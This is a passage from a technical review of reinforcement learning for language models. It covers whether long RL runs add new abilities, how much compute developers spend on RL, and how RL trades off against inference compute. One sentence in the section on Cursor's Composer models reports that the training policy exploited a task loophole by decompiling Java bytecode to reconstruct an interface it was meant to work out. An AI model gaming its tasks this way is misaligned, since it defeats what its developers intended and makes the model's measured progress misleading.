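Over the whole run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The puzzle gain came partly from correcting the answer format. The starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and so failed even simple arithmetic puzzles, which the trained model solved easily. The model often made no meaningful progress on the harder puzzle categories.

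ProRL shows that a plateau can be temporary when the training set is broad and the team keeps intervening. Khatri and colleagues' 7,400-step run and the sustained improvements that Meta and Microsoft AI reported in 2026 also lasted much longer than the short runs above. ProRL reports some tasks on which the starting model failed every attempt and the trained policy succeeded, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning generally adds such abilities.

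### Whether training reaches new problems

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. If the original model already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, training that makes the answer easier to get hasn't added an ability. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from models before and after training, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt or a few per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

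The team checked whether lucky guesses explained this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, after removing problems whose answers a model could guess. Of the problems with clear reasoning, the base model had at least one sound solution to 5 out of 6 and the trained model to 4 out of 6. Code is harder to guess, and the result there was similar. Among about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which the starting model had also solved.

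Training can raise the average pass rate while lowering best@k. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems 2% of the time. If training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero, the average pass rate rises from 2% to 45%, while best@256 falls from 99% to 50%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen et al., 2025) attributes drops in best@k to this kind of interference between problems and to training's tendency to favour solutions that were already likely.

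After 150 steps, best@256 on MATH500 was higher than the base model's 96.2% for all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried. It fell below the base model's score only in the longer GRPO run. Their claim that training narrows what a model can solve is therefore strongest for long training on a small training set.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen and colleagues agree that best@256 falls but dispute that this rules out new abilities. If a policy solves a problem in 1 of 8 attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise best@256, but it can make the policy worse at other problems. When they updated the policy only on problems it had failed in all 8 attempts, best@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's. During ordinary training, the policy also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times,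 but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a clearer case of a new ability, in which a model that reads images learned to navigate mazes. Before training, the model never solved a maze with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. The improvement is large, because a model with even a 0.6% chance of solving a problem would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 512 attempts. Pretraining had probably taught the model little about mazes, whereas the Qwen models in Yue and colleagues' tests had seen a lot of mathematics.

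Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that both sides are right about different stages of training. In their simplified model of choosing a single token, the expected update to a token is proportional to its probability, so early training strengthens good tokens that are already common and barely changes a better one that is rare. Once the common token's probability is close to its maximum, its updates shrink, and occasional samples of the better token can start to shift the policy. Longer training should then recover what was lost early on.

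Evidence from ProRL's models doesn't support much recovery. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include several of ProRL's developers, compared two released ProRL models with their starting model on about 3,400 problems, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The first version gained 36 solvable problems and lost 163. The second gained 48 and lost 175, and 39 of its 48 gains were outside mathematics. The benefit for a single attempt was still very large. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version was right 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, although both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts.

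Wu and colleagues also tracked a separate DAPO run on the same 1.5B starting model. On AIME 2025, best@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% at several checkpoints but was 66.7% at step 300. On OlympiadBench, best@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The gains came early and the losses late, which is the opposite of what the two-stage account predicts, but the run was short and lacked ProRL's resets, so it doesn't refute that account.

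### What would settle the dispute

A convincing test would start with problems that the original model fails to solve in thousands of attempts, then track performance on them through a long training run on varied tasks. Three sources of error make existing results harder to interpret.

Guessing matters more as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 99.97% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 8,192 tries. With that many attempts on AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues found that the starting model solved 93.3% of problems and ProRL solved 83.3%. The starting model's higher score may partly reflect more varied guesses. Evaluating models on code with thorough tests, or on proofs that a program can check, would avoid this problem.

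Chance also moves problems between the solved and unsolved groups. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a sample of that size. Two separate samples from the same model would count the problem as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. This inflates both counts equally, so it can't explain why losses were over three times as common as gains. Sampling the starting model twice would measure the effect.

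How long to train also depends on the model's size and starting point. The tests above used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and most began from models already strong in mathematics. The maze result suggests that training is more likely to add abilities where pretraining taught little.

How long a developer should train depends on how many attempts users will make. If they see one answer, the loss of rare solutions hardly matters. If a program can check hundreds of attempts, the loss may matter a great deal, and stopping earlier is sensible. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 kept about four fifths of the gain in pass rate on three benchmarks and gave a best@256 of 77.4% on OlympiadBench instead of 73.7%.

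### The cost of longer answers

Additional steps become more expensive if the policy's answers grow. Suppose the average length starts at L₀ tokens and rises by g tokens per step. With the same number of rollouts at each step, the tokens generated over M steps are proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{M}(L_0 + g\,t) \;\approx\; L_0 M + \frac{g}{2}M^2$$

When M is large, the second term dominates and compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half that amount for every tenfold increase in compute.

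Gains also approach a ceiling more slowly when measured against compute instead of steps. A sigmoid with steepness B = 2 in steps has B = 1 in compute, so reaching 90% of the possible gain takes 3 times as many steps as reaching half of it, but 9 times as much compute.

The squared term overtakes the other one when answers are about three times as long as at the start. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, passed that point early, as its answers grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. On those figures, the full run generated about 37 times as many tokens as its first 1,000 steps. A pass-or-fail reward gives no more information about a long answer than about a short one, so the policy learned less from each token generated late in the run.

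In other runs, length levels off or barely changes. In the terminal-agent project, the average length rose from 11,500 tokens to about 18,300 and flattened after step 60. ProRL's second stage improved scores with little change in length. A token limit also eventually stops the growth, but Khatri and colleagues found that truncated answers can then destabilise training. When length is constant, 100 times the compute allows 100 times as many steps.

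Penalising length may help, but the form of the penalty matters. In the terminal-agent project, subtracting a length penalty from the reward led to uncontrolled growth past 50 turns, whereas length levelled off near 21 turns in the final version. A developer can plot average length against training steps in a pilot run and use the formula above to estimate the budget for a longer run.

### Signs for stopping, continuing or changing an input

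Gains late in a run are usually too slow to see between neighbouring checkpoints, so comparing the latest score with the score at half as many steps is clearer, provided the test is large enough to detect the difference. These signs apply when answers are checked automatically. With a learned reward, an independent judge should decide when to stop, because over-optimisation can make it necessary to stop sooner.

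| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scores rose clearly since half as many steps | The policy is still learning | Continue, and recalculate the budget if answers are growing |
| Training scores rise but held-out scores don't | The policy has learned what the training set can teach | Add new or harder prompts, or stop |
| Both are flat, and most prompts get uniform results | The prompts are too easy or too hard | Change the difficulty |
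| Both are flat, but many prompts still get mixed results | Noisy updates or a learning rate that has fallen too far | Try a larger batch or a constant learning rate in a short trial |
| Scores drop while KL divergence jumps | Unstable training | Return to the last good checkpoint and reset the reference model and optimiser |
| Answers lengthen but scores don't improve | Repetition or answers that never finish | Penalise unfinished answers before training further |
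| The pass rate rises while best@k falls | Rare solutions are disappearing | Continue if users see one answer, and stop earlier if they will check many |

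## Checking claims about how much compute developers spend on RL

Reinforcement learning runs that last thousands of steps can take a large share of a developer's compute budget, but public figures for that share are hard to compare. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A few months earlier, in May 2025, *How far can reasoning models scale*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, had used an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same project. Measured in FLOP instead of GPU-hours, R1-Zero's share is probably nearer 1%.

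### What a claim counts

Most disagreements between published figures come from a few choices:

| What to check | How it changes the figure |
|---|---|
| RL alone, or all post-training | Post-training also covers supervised fine-tuning, and some developers add further pretraining to a base model |
| Sampling, updates or both | Counting updates alone leaves out about a quarter of the FLOP |
| The final run, or all runs | Experiments and failed runs can take far more compute than the final run |
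| The unit | RL keeps GPUs less busy than pretraining does, so its share is larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP |
| The base of comparison | RL looks large next to a small base model, or next to a budget that leaves out pretraining |
| The source | Developers know their own compute but choose what to publish, while outsiders have to guess the missing inputs |

The easiest detail to overlook is what the RL compute is being compared with. In the *CantoneseLLM v2* project, reinforcement learning used five times as many GPU-hours as all the team's other training, but the team started from models that another developer had pretrained.

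Some figures come directly from the developer, some are outside estimates, and some come from charts whose axes have no numbers. Epoch AI attaches error bands to its estimates in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate nine times out of ten. For a "likely" one the factor is 10, and for a "speculative" one it is 31. The main public figures, in order of time, are:

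| Model | Claim about compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B (2022) | RL used 1.6% as many FLOP as pretraining | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 100,000 H800-hours of RL, 3.75% of pretraining | Hours disclosed, share calculated from them |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | About $10^{23}$ FLOP of RL, under 1% of pretraining | Estimated from disclosed hours |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Ten times as much as o1 | Read off a chart |
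| Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL about equal to pretraining | Read off a chart |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Total training compute below GPT-4.5's | Estimated |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Post-training above the base model's pretraining | Developer's statement, no amounts |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% on "additional training and RL" | Developer's statement, no amounts |

### Converting GPU-hours to FLOP

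The conversion multiplies the chip's peak speed by the time it ran and by its utilisation, the fraction of that peak the run achieved:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{GPU-hours} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

An H800 has a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so R1-Zero's 100,000 hours would have given $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at full speed. Real runs use much less of the peak. Epoch AI takes 30–50% as typical for large training runs, but RL spends most of its time on sampling, where utilisation is lower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining, but its appendix gives 1–10% for RL.

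The table converts R1-Zero's hours at several rates. It compares the results with the roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3, the base model:

| Utilisation during RL | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.6% |
| 10% | $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.2% |
| 20% | $7.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.4% |
| 30% | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.6% |

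The 3.75% figure is a ratio of GPU-hours, and it matches the FLOP ratio only if the GPUs were equally busy in both stages. The ratio of hours is the right one for comparing what the stages cost in GPU time, but the lower figures are the right ones for comparing the run with a scaling law in FLOP.

The number format adds further uncertainty. The H800's peak speed is about 1.5 times as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and some developers generate answers in 8 bits and update the model in 16.

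When a developer publishes token counts instead of hours, the estimate comes from multiplying tokens by parameters and by the FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI did this for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. The run had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. The 10,000 was a midpoint judged by eye from a graph, and the 6 leaves out the sampling pass, but neither matters much when the total is this small.

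For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation should use only the active parameters. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Using the full count would overstate its FLOP by a factor of about 33.

### From InstructGPT to the first reasoning models

Ouyang and colleagues published the compute used to train the 175B version of InstructGPT. PPO took 60 petaFLOP/s-days and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaFLOP/s-day is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so PPO used about $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Pretraining used 56 times as much compute as the two later stages together.

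Leading developers disclosed less in 2023. Even Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's total training compute rests on secondhand reports of its hardware and training duration. The best available statement about the period is general. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts pretraining compute at about 100 times post-training compute for most language models until around September 2024. InstructGPT's ratio is within a factor of two of that.

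RL compute then grew quickly, and the move from learned to verifiable rewards was probably a major cause. Over-optimisation no longer ended runs early, so developers had more reason to keep training, and the longer answers of reasoning models raised the compute for every rollout. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) note that when OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1, the largest gains came in subjects with checkable answers.

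Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When RL uses only 1% of total compute, scaling it first is an easy choice, because multiplying RL by 10 raises the total by only 9%, while tripling pretraining nearly triples it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that every developer was spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He was describing the whole industry, but he would have had direct access only to Anthropic's data.

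### The estimates for 2025

Before DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and cost about $1 million. The published hours rule this out for R1-Zero, because its GPUs couldn't have done that many FLOP even at their 8-bit peak. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $200,000. R1 had a further RL stage, but if that stage took half as many hours as R1-Zero's run, the total would still be only $300,000. The estimate was several times too high, which is a normal error when the estimator has to guess how many tokens a run generated.

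The correction also changes how Llama-Nemotron Ultra and R1 rank by RL compute. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Nemotron, a 253-billion-parameter model that it developed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI converted these to $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is about 0.4% of the base model's pretraining compute and a quarter of Epoch's estimate for R1's RL. But Nemotron used 1.4 times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, on chips with the same peak 16-bit throughput. At 5–20% utilisation, Nemotron's RL would have used between $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

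Nemotron and Phi-4-reasoning also learned from worked solutions written by other reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini respectively, before their own RL began. Part of the RL compute behind their abilities was therefore spent training R1 and o3-mini. A high benchmark score after a small amount of RL doesn't show that so little RL would be enough without solutions from an existing reasoning model.

OpenAI's best-known claim comes from a chart in the o3 launch video, which plots scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. The chart shows the final o3 with ten times the compute of o1, and OpenAI released it only four months later. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it must be RL compute, because the earliest point for o1 has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores around 25%. A model with that little total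 compute, including pretraining, could hardly have done so well. The argument is convincing, but it supports only the ratio between the two models' RL compute, not the amount either used. If o1 had used as much RL compute as R1-Zero, at 30% utilisation, o3 would have used about $10^{24}$ FLOP. OpenAI has published nothing to confirm that assumption about o1.

xAI went further in July 2025. Its launch chart for Grok 4 has bars of about equal height for pretraining and reinforcement learning, with no numbers and no unit. Epoch AI's list of models trained on more than $10^{25}$ FLOP puts Grok 3, the company's previous model, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$. If Grok 4's pretraining was about as large and the bars represent FLOP, its RL also took about $4.6 \times 10^{26}$. If they represent GPU time, with 10% utilisation for RL and 25% for pretraining, the figure falls to $1.8 \times 10^{26}$. Both are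 thousands of times R1-Zero's compute. A month earlier, Patel and Kourabi had described RL spending at AI companies as generally small next to pretraining, so xAI was either an exception or using its bars loosely. A launch chart is an advertisement as well as a disclosure, and this one can't settle which.

For GPT-5, Epoch AI concludes only that the final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It attributes this to OpenAI scaling post-training on a smaller model because the company lacked the time, experiments and data to do the same at GPT-4.5's size. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from January 2026, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

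Together, these claims give a rough upper limit on the compute GPT-5 used after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and $1 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4o. Subtracting the GPT-4o range from the GPT-4.5 estimate leaves at most $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ to $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 28% to 540% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. We therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether GPT-5 used more compute for RL or for pretraining.

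### Cursor's claims in 2026

The most specific statements of 2026 come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a coding model made by scaling reinforcement learning "20x further on the same pretrained model". The company adds that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

Cursor compared pretraining with all of post-training, though people may quote this as RL overtaking pretraining. It published no amounts or unit and didn't name the base model. If post-training was almost entirely RL and only just passed pretraining, RL for the earlier Composer 1 used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, already a larger share than R1-Zero's. The twentyfold increase would then be believable, since it wouldn't require a frontier-sized budget.

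Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor would then have used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot used on the base. But Cursor's share includes continued pretraining on code as well as RL, and Cursor doesn't give the split. RL alone used more compute than the base model if it took more than about 18% of Cursor's share, which is likely.

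We can learn little about the largest developers from these ratios. Cursor started from a finished model, so the RL share of its compute could rise with each new version while the base model's compute stayed fixed. The company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That total includes pretraining, so the RL share could be lower even if the RL compute is higher.

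Cursor's account also shows that growth on this scale requires more and harder tasks as well as GPUs. The policy learned to solve most of its problems during training, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of these, the policy exploited a loophole, once by decompiling Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface that it was supposed to work out. A developer whose tasks have such loopholes can spend more on RL without getting a better model.

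### Final runs and experiments

All the figures so far describe final runs, apart from any that a developer's chart counts differently. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
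| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, while OpenAI's total comes from press reports. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs for all three. The final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D spending depends heavily on one video model, and would be about 12% without that model's training. The shares cover pretraining and post-training together, so we can't tell from them how much of the experimentation was for RL.

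Two accurate claims about a developer's RL spending can differ widely if one counts only the final run and the other includes experiments. If experiments take the same share of RL compute as they do of compute overall, a developer that spent $10 million on a final RL run may have spent $40 million to $100 million on RL altogether. The real share could be higher, because RL recipes were newer and teams had to test rewards, tasks and training settings. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in a study whose longest run took 100,000.

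A growing budget also doesn't imply larger final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5's final run that year was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

### What closed developers leave out

Calculating the RL share for a closed model requires its RL and pretraining compute in the same unit, and a statement of which runs each figure covers. OpenAI hasn't published these for o1, o3 or GPT-5, and xAI hasn't published the numbers behind its chart. Outsiders could estimate the share from rollout counts and answer lengths, but the companies haven't published those either.

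Outsiders can usually estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores, because the two are correlated. This method fails for reasoning models because the extra compute they use when answering also raises their scores. Epoch AI's list therefore has no estimate for o1, o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It includes them only because each probably builds on a base model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.

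### Did RL compute catch up within a year?

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that it could grow no faster than total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year. The time to catch up follows from the gap and the difference in growth rates:

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(F/R)}{g_R - g_F}$$

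R is the RL compute at the start, F the compute of the largest training run, and g_R and g_F are their growth rates in powers of ten per month. Fourfold a year is 0.05. Tenfold every four months, the pace from o1 to o3, is 0.25. The table takes Grok 3 as the largest run and counts from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1:

| RL compute at the start (FLOP) | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 8 months |
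|---|---|---|
| $6 \times 10^{23}$, Erdil's estimate for R1 | 14 months | 39 months |
| $1.1 \times 10^{23}$, R1-Zero at 30% utilisation | 18 months | 49 months |
| $3.6 \times 10^{22}$, R1-Zero at 10% utilisation | 21 months | 55 months |

Correcting the starting point moves the forecast date from March 2026 to between July and October. Halving the growth rate moves it to 2028 or later. The forecast therefore depended mainly on the growth rate, and the evidence for that rate was one interval between two models on an unlabelled chart.

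According to xAI, RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute by July 2025, two months after the forecast. Cursor's post-training had overtaken its base model's pretraining by February 2026, though probably at a much smaller scale than the largest runs. There are no figures to test for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In September 2025, Epoch AI still expected RL compute to have room to grow, but wrote that the pace of growth couldn't continue for "much more than a year". Catch-up within about a year is therefore plausible for xAI but unconfirmed for the other frontier developers.

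Arithmetic supports the predicted slowdown better than observation does. If RL takes a share s of a training budget, multiplying RL compute by 10 multiplies the whole budget by 1 + 9s, which is 1.09 at a share of 1%, 1.9 at 10% and 5.5 at 50%. Growing tenfold every four months means growing a thousandfold a year, and no developer can sustain that once RL is half of a budget that grows fourfold a year. But nobody outside the companies can see whether the slowdown has begun, or when.

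Safety pauses in 2026 make the trend harder to read. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training for deployment and a hold on its largest planned RL run, which ended on August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. If compute grows tenfold every four months, a two-week delay leaves it only about a quarter lower than it would have been. A longer interruption would matter more, and in late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

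Slower growth in RL compute during late 2026 could therefore come from these pauses, a shortage of good tasks, or the budget limit that Epoch AI described. Telling these causes apart would require data on the RL GPU-hours and run dates for at least three successive models from one developer.

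## Choosing between more RL training and more compute at inference

As RL budgets approach the size of pretraining budgets, developers have to weigh further RL against letting the finished model reason for longer on each question, which also raises scores. Developers pay for RL once, while longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. The best-known estimate of this trade-off is in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025; revised a month later as *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He concluded that RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) as inference compute to produce the same gain.

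### Ord's exchange rate

Ord began with two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1 in September 2024. Both plot accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute, and both cover a hundredfold range. One varies the compute for RL training and the other the compute for inference. The points in each graph lie close to a straight line, so he compared the slopes:

1. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
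2. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase.
3. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, and the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Tripling inference, which is about half an order of magnitude, matches 10 times the RL. A hundredfold increase in inference matches 10,000 times the RL.

The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much. Accuracy gains must shrink near 100%, and a log-odds calculation, which allows for this, gives about 11,000 times.

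Ord checked the RL slope against the chart from the o3 launch video, where accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, close to the earlier slope.

Ord also compared models at different token counts. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the exchange rate predicts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. He notes that this would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute.

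The GPT-5 comparison adds little support for the exchange rate, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's RL compute. The tenfold increase is inferred from the exchange rate, so it can't also be evidence for it. The o3 comparison is better evidence, but the two models may also differ in training data and methods. If those differences account for some of the token savings, ten times more RL compute was worth less than three times more inference compute.

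### What each option costs

Suppose pretraining costs P, RL costs rP, and the developer expects to spend I on inference over the model's lifetime. Tenfold RL adds 9rP to the training bill, and tripling the tokens in every answer adds 2I to the inference bill. If both give the same gain, more RL is cheaper when

$$9rP < 2I \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad I > 4.5\,rP$$

| RL share before the increase (r) | Tenfold RL multiplies the training bill by | Added cost | RL is cheaper if lifetime inference exceeds |
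|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.09P | 0.045P |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9P | 0.45P |
| 1 | 5.5 | 9P | 4.5P |
| 10 | 9.2 | 90P | 45P |

At r = 0.01, more RL is the better choice for almost any model that people will use. If lifetime inference spending is twice the pretraining cost P, tripling inference adds 4P, while increasing RL tenfold adds 0.09P. At r = 1, the level xAI's chart implied for Grok 4, increasing RL tenfold adds 9P, so tripling inference is less than half as expensive.

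The total compute used for inference over a model's lifetime depends on how many people use the model. According to Villalobos and Atkinson's Epoch AI report, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. In their formulas an inference is one token, so a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP would use about $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per token. Total inference compute would match training compute after about 3 trillion tokens, which a service generating 100 billion tokens a day would reach in a month. A research group that wants answers to a few hard questions would never reach that point and should usually use longer reasoning instead of more RL training.

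Developers can also increase RL by less than tenfold, or increase both RL and inference. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum discussion, Ord recommended dividing compute among pretraining, RL and inference in proportion to how much doubling each one improves the model, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2. On his estimates, doubling inference is worth twice as much as doubling RL, so RL should get about half as much compute as inference.

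A developer with r = 1 and I = 2P is already at that balance. To match the gain from tripling inference with the least extra compute, the developer would multiply both RL and inference compute by about 2.1, which adds about 3.2P. Tripling inference alone adds 4P, and increasing RL tenfold adds 9P. This assumes that the gains from RL and inference add up.

### Weak points in the exchange rate

OpenAI's original graphs had no numbers on the compute axes, so Ord inferred the hundredfold range from their spacing. His revised paper includes a later version of the graphs that shows relative compute and confirms the range. The absolute amounts of compute are still unknown, and he estimated both slopes from a few points.

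If the policy's answers grew longer during training, some of the gain in OpenAI's RL graph came from extra inference, and RL at a fixed answer length helped less than it appears to. Steady growth in answer length can also halve the curve's slope against compute by itself, so a developer who controls length might get a steeper curve than OpenAI did.

The RL slope also comes from a single benchmark, AIME, the only one for which Ord knew of published RL training curves from OpenAI. He did find a similar inference slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. He also acknowledges that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80%, however many tokens the model uses.

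RL and inference are also not independent, because RL teaches a model to make use of long reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how much better the trained model would have been with the same number of tokens, and credited the rest of the gain to longer reasoning:

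| Benchmark | Gain at the same token count | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the trained model's reasoning was up to 30 times as long as the earlier model's. The table is good evidence that users must pay for longer answers to get most of the benefit of RL. But RL taught the model to reason productively at that length, so a developer can't get those 28 points by skipping RL and buying more tokens for the earlier model.

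RL training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other only while adding either one still improves performance. Once more tokens stop helping a model, no amount of inference compute can replace further RL training.

### Epoch AI's reply and Ord's later position

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks that a model can solve with more inference. It adds that the returns to inference may be even better than Ord estimated, because he mostly left out methods such as best-of-n. It also agrees that RL unlocks harder tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs, which users have to pay for.

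Epoch AI objects to the exchange rate mainly because the data are limited and come from early methods. It cites Khatri and colleagues' study, in which the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of a GRPO baseline. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the training cost. Epoch AI expects that better methods, and especially better and more varied tasks, have since improved the returns.

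The cost comparison is sensitive to the RL slope. If that slope doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, ten times as much RL training would give the same gain as ten times as much inference compute. RL would then be cheaper whenever I > rP. At r = 1, the inference cost above which RL is cheaper would fall from 4.5 times the pretraining cost to the pretraining cost itself. The inference costs of many widely used models could lie between those two values.

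However, the ScaleRL result doesn't show that OpenAI's slope can double. OpenAI hasn't published its method for o1, which may have been better than that GRPO baseline. Epoch AI notes that the study used much less compute than o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues' later tests suggest that once a recipe is stable, further refinements bring smaller improvements.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of inference for a given task falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. A task that costs $50,000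 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one.

The decline comes from cheaper chips, more efficient software, smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones, and more concise reasoning. Epoch AI warns that the decline might slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, since models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

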